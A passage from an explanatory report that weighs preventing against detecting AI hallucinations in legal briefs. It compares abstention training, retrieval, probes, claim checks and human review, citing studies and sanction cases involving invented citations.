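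Some evidence suggests that the remaining errors can become harder to find. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer of the errors that sampling can detect but no fewer of the repeated errors that it misses. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o models cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did, and obscure cases take more work to verify. Hintsanen's test is too small to show whether this happens. For GPT-3.5-turbo, if independence held, we would expect about 1.4 remaining errors in 50 questions, and the combined system made two.

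### What each measure can reach

| Measure | Errors it can reach | Errors it tends to leave | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to abstain | Guesses about facts the model hasn't learned | Falsehoods it learned as facts | Training, and some lost right answers | The developer, or anyone able to fine-tune the model |
| Approved documents | Missing or outdated facts | Misreadings, and errors in the documents | Keeping the collection current | Whoever runs the system |
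| A ban on a use | Every error in that use | Errors from people who ignore the ban | Lost benefits, and enforcement | Employers, courts and regulators |
| A probe | Errors that leave a pattern in activations | Errors based on strong associations | Labelled answers and false alarms | Anyone who can read the activations |
| A claim check | Claims that available evidence contradicts or fails to support | Omissions, and errors repeated in the evidence | Searches and reviews for each answer | Anyone with the answer and the evidence |
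| Checking by a person | Errors that person can recognise | Errors hidden by haste or misplaced trust | Staff time | Authors, opponents and readers |

Access to evidence can limit a check as much as the quality of the detector. The GPT-5 agent found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because many page numbers appear only in paid legal databases. The test also included 132 correct citations that a lookup in a free database couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

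### The case for prevention first

Preventing a model's error removes the need for someone to catch it. Checks by people failed at Sullivan & Cromwell and in the Delaware case even though both firms had policies and training. More rules of the same kind would still rely on people to check the output, whereas a more accurate model helps even careless users. It also helps people without lawyers, who often can't afford the databases they would need to check a citation.

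Prevention also spares other people extra work. When the author of a brief doesn't check it, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. A New York judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, but most of this work probably goes unpaid. The work grows with the volume of text, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document.

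Prevention lowers the share of a detector's flags that are correct, from 47% to 30% in the worked example when the measures act independently. But it also leaves reviewers with fewer answers to read and fewer errors that they could miss.

### The case for detection

People harmed by a model's error often have no control over the model. Opposing counsel couldn't retrain the tools behind the false briefs, and UBS had no say in how KPMG wrote its report, but both could check the text against the facts. The same checks also catch human mistakes. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten citation errors by lawyers in briefs from before 2022.

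Prevention can also get worse without anyone noticing. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 invented citations at five times the rate of the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A law firm that switched to GPT-5.1 expecting fewer invented citations could discover the increase only by checking citations.

Even a low error rate may be too high when one mistake can lead to a sanction. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being invented, and the chances are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At 6.57% per citation, the chance is 74%. A lawyer with access to a legal database can reasonably look up all 20 cases.
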